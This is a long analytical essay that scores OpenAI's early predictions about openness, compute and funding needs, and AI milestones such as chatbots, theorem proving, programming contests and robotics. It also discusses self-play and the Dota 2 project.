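OpenAI still published a long and detailed paper on GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, but it did not release the model's weights (its trained parameters). Customers instead sent text to OpenAI's computers through an interface and got text back. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that the company could cut off anyone who misused it. Only the last reason concerns safety. That September, OpenAI licensed the underlying model exclusively to Microsoft.

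OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and this time withheld the science as well. The technical report contained test results and a discussion of risks, but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more at that point, though he expected this to change.

OpenAI cited only safety for keeping the weakest of these models closed, and gave more weight to commercial reasons as the models became stronger. The safety reasons may still have been sincere, since keeping a model on its own computers does let a company stop misuse. But after 2019 each closure also suited OpenAI's business, so these decisions are poor evidence of how much it would have given up for safety alone.

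OpenAI has also given two accounts of what it originally believed. In February 2023, three weeks before GPT-4, it published a plan for AGI in which it proposed to share access through its interface and open-source some things. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that it had been wrong about openness and had moved away from "thinking we should release everything". A year later Musk sued, claiming that OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft had undermined an original mission of creating open-source technology (Rai, 2024). OpenAI answered that Musk had always understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted Sutskever's 2016 email. The founders' correspondence supports the second account much better, and the first may reflect what they had said in interviews.

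Altman has since changed his mind about GPT-2. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear of releasing its weights "a misplaced worry", but credited the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adjust to each. He is surely right about the model, which is harmless by present standards. The 2019 worry underestimated how capable a model had to be before it was dangerous. But the mistake did little harm. It delayed the full release of one model by nine months, and OpenAI learned something about how people used the smaller versions. If OpenAI had instead released the weights and they had proved dangerous, it could not have taken them back.

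### Open weights return

At the start of 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that could compete with OpenAI's best. Less than two weeks later, in a question session on Reddit, someone asked Altman about releasing weights. He answered that "we have been on the wrong side of history here", but added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue wasn't the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

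In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. It did not release the training data or the weights of its strongest model, GPT-5, which came out two days later through OpenAI's own services. Altman had delayed the open models for more safety tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are out. To test the larger model, OpenAI's staff trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell below the company's threshold for high risk. Altman presented the models as an American foundation for other developers to build on. Competition was one reason for the release, as it had been for OpenAI's greater secrecy in 2023.

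In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. Other companies are trying to catch up. The Paris company Mistral released its Large 4 model with open weights, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, October 2026). On 1 December Amazon released Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Small models have spread furthest. In November Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on his laptop.

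Alexander's Dr. Amoral can now download a very capable model and train away its safeguards. He is months behind the leaders and would need a great many chips to catch up, as Hibbard's reply to Alexander suggested. Bostrom's imagined team needed a lead of about that length to finish its safety work. The leading labs can't count on having that long, because their closest rivals are other closed labs.

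### Scoring the three claims

Sutskever's claim that openness would help recruiting was probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Wired's article described Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, turning down offers of two or three times his market value, and presented the freedom to share research as what OpenAI offered instead. But Zaremba's own explanation was that he was drawn to OpenAI's mission because he felt the big companies were partly trying to stop OpenAI from existing. Publishing also can't have distinguished OpenAI very much, since by Bostrom's account researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published too. Money also mattered. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

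Still, Bostrom had an independent reason to expect the effect, because researchers build their reputations by publishing, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain. OpenAI was a new lab trying to hire those people, so secrecy would presumably have hurt it. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from Sutskever's email that openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic", which slightly overstates the case. Sutskever gave recruitment as the reason for sharing *everything*, and in the same email he insisted that everyone should share in the benefits. He also expected the recruiting advantage to be temporary, and OpenAI had no obvious trouble hiring after it stopped publishing its methods.

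The forecast that OpenAI would become less open was correct. Sutskever gave no date, so a delay ratio can't be calculated, but OpenAI first withheld something major about 37 months after his email. The forecast deserves only moderate credit as foresight because the people who made it could also make it come true. The forecast in the Charter was less accurate because it was more specific. In it, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. They did in 2019, but by 2023 its chief scientist was giving competition as the main reason. Altman's statement to Levy that all of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone counts as a commitment, and OpenAI broke it.

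Whether AI has become widely distributed depends on what people are supposed to have. If they are supposed to have access, the founders were right on a scale few people would have believed in 2015. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and anyone with a good laptop can run a smaller model without a company's permission. OpenAI now describes its aim in terms of access too, with a 2026 goal, quoted by The Decoder, to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

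OpenAI's founding strategy scores much lower if the measure is control over the strongest systems. A few companies decide what frontier models will do, who may use them and at what price. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* observed that Altman's 2026 alternative to concentrated power is access for users, not a range of competing providers, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still call the result decentralised. In 2015 Musk told Levy that he wanted many AIs rather than a few. There are now many, but OpenAI's openness contributed only modestly to that. Most of the open weights come from its competitors, several of them in China, which the founders probably didn't expect.

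The argument that having many AIs is safer remains untested in the situation Altman described, where one powerful system goes badly wrong and the others have to contain it. He was still making a version of the argument in April 2026, when he wrote that as models get better at hacking, defenders must quickly use the same models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

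## How much computing power and money AGI would need

A few companies control the strongest AI systems largely because hardly anyone else can pay for them. OpenAI's founders did not foresee this in 2015, when they thought a small group of very good researchers could lead the field on a modest budget. Over the next three years, they revised that view in writing and gave figures.

### The billion-dollar pledge

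Brockman and Altman first planned to raise $100 million. In a November 2015 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Brockman that this would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion instead and promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave the $1 billion figure but said it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years".

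*Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024) reports that donors eventually gave OpenAI $137 million in cash. OpenAI wrote earlier that year that less than $45 million had come from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The $1 billion pledge was therefore too high by a factor of about 7, while the $100 million that Musk found hopeless was too low by a factor of only 1.4. If the others gave $90 million, Musk had promised about $910 million and paid less than 5% of it. But he had set no date, and in September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, so it is probably fairer to call his promise withdrawn than broken.

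Microsoft and Google also each gave OpenAI computing credits and discounts worth $50 million or more, and Amazon gave $1.8 million. Even as a charity, OpenAI got a large part of its resources from big cloud companies, including Google, which it was founded to compete with.

### Sutskever changes his mind

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He said computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. In his view, top people produced the ideas, and massive clusters mattered less, though they were "very worth getting". OpenAI's 2024 account of its early beliefs is almost the same, so it is accurate on this point.

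By June 2017 Sutskever had more or less reversed the ranking. He told Musk that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. In July he argued that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only lacked the hardware to work. He said breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers who wait longer lose track of what they were trying, so the speed of the machines limited what anyone could discover. He thought that with enough hardware researchers would find the right algorithms, much as physicists would soon work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

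He asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000, so OpenAI would still have only a twentieth as many. OpenAI's hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. Brockman reported the next day that Musk had told them to do what they needed to about the GPUs.

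Sutskever correctly expected to need more computing power but greatly underestimated how much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. That is 340 times the number of GPUs he asked for, and each H100 is much faster than a 2017 GPU.

The 95% claim looks too strong. In 2024 OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development, and Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of this went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on work such as smaller trials, artificial training data and basic research. Some of those trials were no doubt large by 2017 standards, but a lab that got nearly all its progress from a few big runs would be unlikely to split its budget this way.

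The seven-to-ten-day rule has also failed for the biggest models. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, lasted between 90 and 165 days. Researchers probably still choose their methods in experiments short enough to keep in their heads, then commit to one long run. If so, the rule describes research reasonably well but is a poor guide to how much hardware a lab needs.

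### Ten times faster every year

The $10 billion figure appeared beside a second forecast, about chips. Sutskever saw "good reason to believe" that deep-learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for the next four to five years. Several companies were designing chips for neural networks. At that rate, hardware would be 10,000 times faster by July 2021 or 100,000 times faster by July 2022. The table compares his predicted rate with two growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

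| | Growth per year | After four years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's 2017 forecast for hardware | 10× | 10,000× | 100,000× |
| Compute used to train a frontier language model, since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | 625× | 3,125× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 4.9× | 7.3× |

Read strictly, "hardware will speed up" means that chips will deliver more performance per dollar. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49 times a year, a 10,000-fold improvement takes about 23 years, a delay ratio of 5.8. Epoch AI's figure starts in 2023, after the forecast period had ended, so this calculation extrapolates backwards, but the earlier rate would have to have been much faster for the forecast to hold.

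A more favorable reading counts only the compute used for a single model, since Sutskever cared mostly about the size of experiments. If that compute grows fivefold a year, the 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years, a delay ratio of only 1.4. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

But most of the growth in training compute came from labs spending more, and a much smaller part came from better chips. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49, the yearly gain from better chips, gives 5.2, which is almost exactly the yearly growth in training compute. Sutskever had also expected to spend more, but he expected better chips to account for far more of the growth.

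Assuming he meant $10 billion of hardware bought after the speed-up, the same computing power would now cost between $2 trillion and $24 trillion if chips had improved at Epoch AI's rate since his email. This estimate is crude, and nobody knows whether AGI needs anything like that much computing power. But because the budget depends so heavily on one growth rate, he should have given a much wider range than "less than $10B".

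### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, for a total increase of more than 300,000 times. This was growth of roughly tenfold a year, very close to Sutskever's rate. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years" and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

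A forecast worded like that can hardly fail, but a planner who extended the trend line would have overestimated the growth in training compute. Since 2020, training compute has doubled every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI. In the time it took to grow 10,000-fold, tenfold growth each year would have increased it about 500,000-fold, an overestimate by a factor of 50.

OpenAI had the numbers to see roughly when training compute could no longer keep growing tenfold a year. It thought that the hardware behind the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, and it considered absolute limits "far away" because the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If the hardware cost $5 million at the start and compute per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, a lab would have to multiply its spending by 6.7 every year to sustain the trend, and the hardware for one training run would cost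 $1 trillion by the autumn of 2024. Longer runs would have postponed this somewhat, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training. OpenAI did write that cost would eventually limit the trend, and on these figures that limit was about six years away.

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" attributed the growth in training compute partly to better chips, but mostly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and to organisations willing to pay for them. That is still a fair description of what happened afterwards, and it has held up better than the trend itself.

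The same analysis contains some evidence for Sutskever's older view that ideas matter most. In an appendix, OpenAI listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, which Google researchers published in June 2017, the month of Sutskever's 95% email. OpenAI put the compute for that paper at 0.089 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). An earlier translation system had used 79, nearly 900 times as much. Researchers could find the idea with a small experiment, but they needed large clusters to learn how useful it was.

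### One training run and the whole bill

Whether $10 billion was too low depends on what it had to cover. The final training run of a single model still costs far less. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low figures multiply to about $130 million and the high ones to about $1.2 billion, with a middle value near $400 million.

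Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of training costs up to July 2026. The most expensive run is still estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. In 2024 Amodei thought developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). On Epoch AI's estimates, he was at least two years early. *The rising costs* itself projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate, which could still happen.

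*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, most likely for training models. That payment to Microsoft was more than Sutskever had expected all the hardware for AGI to cost.

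The $10 billion should also be compared with the whole bill, because Sutskever listed it among the things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", and a business has to pay for its failed experiments. In 2019, OpenAI similarly thought it would have to raise "on the order of $10B" to build AGI. Epoch AI's $5 billion for research computing in 2024 and the $10.59 billion for 2025 add up to almost $16 billion, and OpenAI was still short of AGI as its Charter defines it. So the 2017 figure was too low by a factor of at least about 1.6. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Sutskever was counting hardware to buy, while OpenAI mostly rents and so also pays for electricity, buildings and Microsoft's profit. But the factor is growing quickly.

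OpenAI plans to spend much more. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) put the figure at $750 billion by July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported $856 billion from a presentation that same month. Stan warns that this last figure includes infrastructure and may not measure the same thing as the first. Much of the money will also go on running models for customers, which Sutskever wasn't counting. Even if only a quarter of it goes on research, that is more than twenty times his estimate.

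OpenAI has already signed contracts for much of this spending. Bao and Zhang (2026), in the Chinese-language article *OpenAI expects compute spending of $750 billion by 2030*, list $250 billion for Microsoft's cloud, $138 billion for Amazon's over eight years, and Oracle data centres that will draw six gigawatts. OpenAI reportedly still considers itself very short of compute.

OpenAI's extravagance can't be the main reason the early estimates were low, because Anthropic has run a leaner business and its costs have also risen steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023.

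### Whether AGI gets cheaper later

Sutskever wrote that AGI could "ultimately" be built for under $10 billion. That word may make his estimate easier to defend, because the first team to reach some ability also pays for the approaches that fail, and later teams could spend less. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works can copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. According to *Compute & Hardware*, an online reference page, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months.

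If the computing power needed for a fixed capability halves every eight months, it falls 2.8-fold each year. Chips also improve 1.49-fold each year, so the cost of reproducing that capability falls about 4.2-fold annually. If the first AGI cost the entire $856 billion, rebuilding it would cost less than $10 billion about three years later, or four and a half years later at the slow end of the range.

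So the sentence in the email may well come true. But the saving is less dependable than the smooth rate suggests. The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 91% of the recent progress in algorithms at the largest scale, and nobody can plan when another such change will come.

The bigger problem with this defence is that Sutskever wanted the money so that OpenAI could be early. He told Musk that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A lab that waits for the price to fall can't do that, because another lab will already have set those conditions. The $10 billion figure could still prove right as an estimate of what AGI will eventually cost, but it was too low as a budget for OpenAI's strategy.

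### Who would pay

In September 2017, after talks with Musk about a for-profit company had collapsed, the founders considered relying on donations again. Shivon Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Donors gave $137 million in total, including what they had given before that conversation, so Altman's estimate was closer. In January 2018 the founders considered and dropped an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public.

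Karpathy's email to Musk at the end of that month contains the most detailed funding forecast in the correspondence. He wrote that DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and might now be half a billion a year. Alphabet, with a profit of about $20 billion, could easily afford this, but OpenAI could not. He thought turning OpenAI into a for-profit would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract from research. He expected that attaching OpenAI to another large company, such as Apple or Amazon, would fail because the companies were too different. He saw Tesla as the only hope of "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade", once it had solved full self-driving in perhaps two or three years. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right".

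Karpathy was right that OpenAI could not go on as it was and that investors would come if they could earn a return, but he was wrong about Tesla. After OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, it raised a first round of over $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2025 it spent $34 billion, well above the annual profit that had made Google look unbeatable. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon, one of the two companies Karpathy had named as a bad match. Amazon invested without absorbing OpenAI, which is perhaps why it worked. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the round eventually reached $122 billion. Karpathy may still be right about the word "sustainable" in his forecast, which covers the decade ending in January 2028.

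Microsoft was an unlikely backer for OpenAI. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI evaluate and promote Microsoft's tools. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped them. By December 2018, Altman was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. He told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Less than three months later, he was discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

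Nine days after Altman's reassurance, Musk gave OpenAI a conditional 0% chance of relevance, which can't be scored. He also wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He was right about the amount, but OpenAI didn't need it immediately and would have been wrong to give up without it. OpenAI raised only a little over $1.1 billion in 2019 and had GPT-3 the next summer. By 2024 its costs had reached $12.5 billion a year. Nobody else in the surviving emails came as close to predicting the amount.

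OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 post that by early 2017 "we all understood" the mission would take billions of dollars a year. The 2017 emails don't quite support this. That July, Sutskever estimated that hardware would cost under $10 billion in total. In August, he and Brockman wanted to start by raising "much more than $100M" because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much, and Zilis thought $200 million to $1 billion might satisfy them. Exponential growth in spending could have brought it to billions a year by the end, so OpenAI's account isn't exactly false. But Musk was the first to write "billions per year" in the published correspondence, in an email telling OpenAI it was failing.

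OpenAI was more candid about its misjudgements that December. It admitted that it had first thought computing clusters mattered less than ideas, had then needed far more capital than donors would give, and now "once again" needed more than it had imagined. Every time OpenAI revised its estimate of the money it needed, the estimate rose.

### Staff, chips and revenue

The hiring plans were more accurate than the spending plans, at least for the first year. In January 2018 Brockman wanted OpenAI to have 100 people by the end of 2018, 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020. It had around 100 in March 2019, so the first target was almost exactly right. Meeting the second would have required another 200 hires in nine months. The emails give no later headcounts, and the later targets depended on money that OpenAI did not yet have. Staff also turned out to be a smaller expense than hardware.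 Epoch AI found in its 2024 study that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model and hardware 47–67%.

Brockman also listed custom AI hardware among the things OpenAI "must build" in the next three years, and Sutskever had hoped to lock in "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. Instead, OpenAI spent the following years renting other companies' machines. Bao and Zhang report that the chipmaker Broadcom is now working to deploy OpenAI's first custom chip, with most of the deployment planned for its 2027 financial year. The hardware Brockman wanted within three years is therefore taking almost nine, a delay ratio of about 3.

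The worst forecast about money concerned where it would come from. In the draft post that Altman sent Musk in March 2019, OpenAI planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make money "only once we've created safe AGI", though it was open to licensing and other sources that would not distract it. The forecast deserves some leniency because it was a hope and came with an exception, but it lasted little more than a year. OpenAI later explained that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI in order to raise more capital, so it built its first product.

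The 2019 plan assumed that AGI would make revenue easy to earn, but OpenAI now needs revenue to pay for developing AGI. It took in $13 billion in 2025, ahead of its $10 billion target. But *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below internal expectations. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the last quarter, more than the whole hardware budget of 2017. In the July presentation OpenAI projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, against roughly $36 billion this year, which would require growth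 of about 77% a year for four years.

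## OpenAI's 2017 milestones and its expected route to AGI

Sutskever's email of 12 July 2017, in which he asked Musk for more GPUs, also contains the most specific forecast of AI capabilities in OpenAI's early correspondence. He wrote that within three years (by July 2020), robotics "should be completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots, "though no one should pass the Turing test". OpenAI published the whole passage. The table gives the first event that meets a fair reading of each prediction.

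| Forecast for July 2020 | First event on a fair reading | Date | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing chatbots | ChatGPT | November 2022 | 1.8 |
| No machine passes the Turing test | None had passed by the deadline | | Correct |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | Perfect score at the university world finals | September 2025 | At least 2.7 |
| AI proves a long-standing theorem | From a minor Erdős problem to famous conjectures | January to November 2026 | 2.8 to 3.1 |
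| Robotics completely solved | Not yet | | At least 3.1 |

Every ability on the list came late or hasn't come. The mistaken hardware forecast partly explains this, because Sutskever expected these results from chips that would get ten times faster every year.

### Chatbots and the Turing test

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 5.4 years after the email, and so missed its three-year deadline for chatbots. It just met the deadline if GPT-3 counts, since GPT-3 could hold a conversation of sorts and OpenAI opened it to selected customers in June 2020. ChatGPT is a fairer choice because millions of ordinary people found it worth talking to.

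"Convincing" could also mean that people mistake the program for a person. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test of this in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. GPT-3.5, from the model family behind the first ChatGPT, passed in 20% of games, while ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, passed in 22%. The best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7%, and people passed in 66%. GPT-4 therefore fits Sutskever's description almost exactly. It came out in March 2023, so the delay ratio is 1.9.

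When a machine first passed the Turing test depends on the version of the test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans, and counted this as a pass in the two-player version. Turing's original game is harder because the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to choose between them. Jones and Bergen ran this version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with chats of only five minutes. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. Judges did best when they said something strange or told the machine to ignore its instructions.

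Either date is years after July 2020, so Sutskever's negative forecast was right. It was also fairly easy to get right, since most hard things don't happen in any given three years. He deserves more credit for expecting a period in which chatbots would be convincing but still fail the test. That period did occur, and it lasted between one and a half and two and a half years.

### Programming contests and theorems

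Nineteen months after the deadline, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median human entrant in online programming contests. Results that could count as winning came in the summer of 2025. In July, an OpenAI model finished second in the heuristic final of AtCoder, a Japanese contest series, behind Psyho, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI. In August, an OpenAI system scored high enough for sixth place among the human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In September, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main contest for university teams, where the best human team solved eleven.

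One win in three attempts isn't consistent winning. Altman was suitably careful in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), writing that OpenAI had an AI that could do better than "most of our smartest people" at the hardest intellectual competitions. The ratio of 2.7 uses the ICPC result, so it is a minimum.

It is harder to say when the theorem forecast was met. Read loosely, it was met in 1996, 21 years before Sutskever made it, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that had defeated good mathematicians. But EQP searched for proofs by fixed rules and did not learn from data, so Sutskever presumably had something else in mind.

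In January 2026 GPT-5.2, together with a proof-writing system called Aristotle, solved a problem that Paul Erdős and others had posed in the 1970s but few people had worked on. A stricter standard would require a problem that many strong mathematicians had attacked, and AI had certainly solved one by the autumn. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, and supplied a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed in November, also with AI. The stricter standard hardly changes the score, raising it from 2.8 for the Erdős problem to 3.1 for the famous ones. Sutskever's forecast required only one theorem, which was modest compared with what eventually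 happened.

### Robotics and a sceptic's dates

Robotics is the clear failure. "Completely solved" has no agreed meaning, but it should at least cover ordinary housework in an unfamiliar house. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote that no robot could yet reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing. Shortly before, a humanoid at games in Beijing had run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt. Laundry is harder for a robot than sprinting because clothes change shape when picked up, while a running track is predictable.

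The best numbers come from a manufacturer, the Californian company Figure. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure tried its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to the robots, on tasks such as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and they finished 56% of the trials. Outsiders can't easily check results like this. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, complains that people have no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try, so they judge progress by videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

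Some people expected this. On 1 January 2018, less than six months after Sutskever's email, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes, published a list of dated predictions. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home no earlier than 2026, and a robot that could help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028. In his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks found no laboratory demonstration of the household robot and no dependable demonstration of even one of the care tasks. Figure has since published its home trials, which may partly answer his complaint that the "homes" in such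 demonstrations are film sets. If Brooks is right about hands, the delay ratio for robotics will end up above 4.

Brooks's record needs some discounting, because a "no earlier than" prediction comes true by default when progress is slow, and because he scores his own predictions. He also runs a company that makes warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt humanoids. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo had service in five major cities in 2025. Brooks objects that remote staff can still give the cars commands. That is true, but most passengers would probably say he was too pessimistic. Even so, his dates for robots have held up far better than Sutskever's, and he was closer on chatbots too. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a program that could keep track of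 a long conversation no earlier than 2023, with deployed systems in 2025.

### "Waking up to AGI"

After listing the milestones, Sutskever wrote that "in as little as four years" an overnight experiment might use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm". He expected researchers to find the algorithm two to four years after that, which puts AGI between July 2023 and July 2025.

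The statement about 2021 is almost impossible to score because it gives no probability and could never turn out wrong if nobody had the right algorithm. The window for finding the algorithm is easier to check. Sutskever didn't define AGI in the email, but OpenAI's standard was "virtually every intellectual task" in 2015 and most economically valuable work in its Charter, published the April after the email. No system met either standard by July 2025. The delay ratio, measured up to December 2026, is at least 1.2 from the late end of the window and 1.6 from the early end.

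Sutskever's prediction can be read more generously. If present methods can reach AGI with only more compute and data, then researchers had found the right algorithm by about 2024, and he was wrong only about how much scale it would need. Nobody can settle this until AGI exists. But he also wrote that researchers would find the algorithm by experimenting "in a competitive multiagent simulation", and present methods didn't come from such simulations.

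### Why self-play looked like a path to general intelligence

The simulation was central to the plan. In an update to Musk on 12 June 2017, Sutskever headed one section "Self play as a key path to AGI". The idea was to put several agents in a simulated world and reward whichever one beat the others. At first they all play badly, so a slightly better move is enough to win. Training makes every copy of the agent more likely to use that move, so winning again requires a better one.

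Sutskever called this getting "something out of nothing". The rules of a game can be simple while the best strategy is immensely complex. An agent whose opponents are as clever as itself can always gain by becoming cleverer, "without bound", whereas a network that learns to sort photographs has nothing left to learn once it sorts them all correctly. OpenAI was already training simulated robots to wrestle, which he hoped would give them dexterity, and getting other agents to invent a language so they could cooperate. With a rich enough world and enough compute, the intelligence needed to win might become general.

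This was a reasonable bet in 2017. Human intelligence presumably evolved at least partly through competition with other humans, and AlphaGo had just beaten the best Go players in the world. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path", which AlphaGo and Dota had "validated".

They had validated self-play only as a way to win a game. An agent trained this way learns only what helps it win, and knowing what a contract is or why milk goes off doesn't help it win at Go or Dota. For self-play to produce general intelligence, either the designers would have to put nearly everything an AGI needs to understand into the simulation, or the agent would have to transfer its skills to the real world. Sutskever knew this was a problem. One of the missing ideas he listed in the July email was how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. OpenAI also had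 a project on learning new games quickly, and in June he reported on it, "Fundamentally, we're not where we want to be".

### What Dota 2 and the robot hand achieved

OpenAI's program mastered a one-on-one version of Dota 2 in August 2017. The full game has five players on each side, lasts about 45 minutes and hides most of the map from each team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that learned the full game. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. It was rewarded for winning, with extra points for things like collecting resources. It played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the other 20%.

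On 13 April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although humans abandoned over 3,000 of them. Altman had told Musk to expect a tournament in the first quarter of 2019, so the match was 13 days late. He had also promised "an unrestricted game", but OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the 117 characters, and hand-written rules decided some matters, such as the order in which it bought items.

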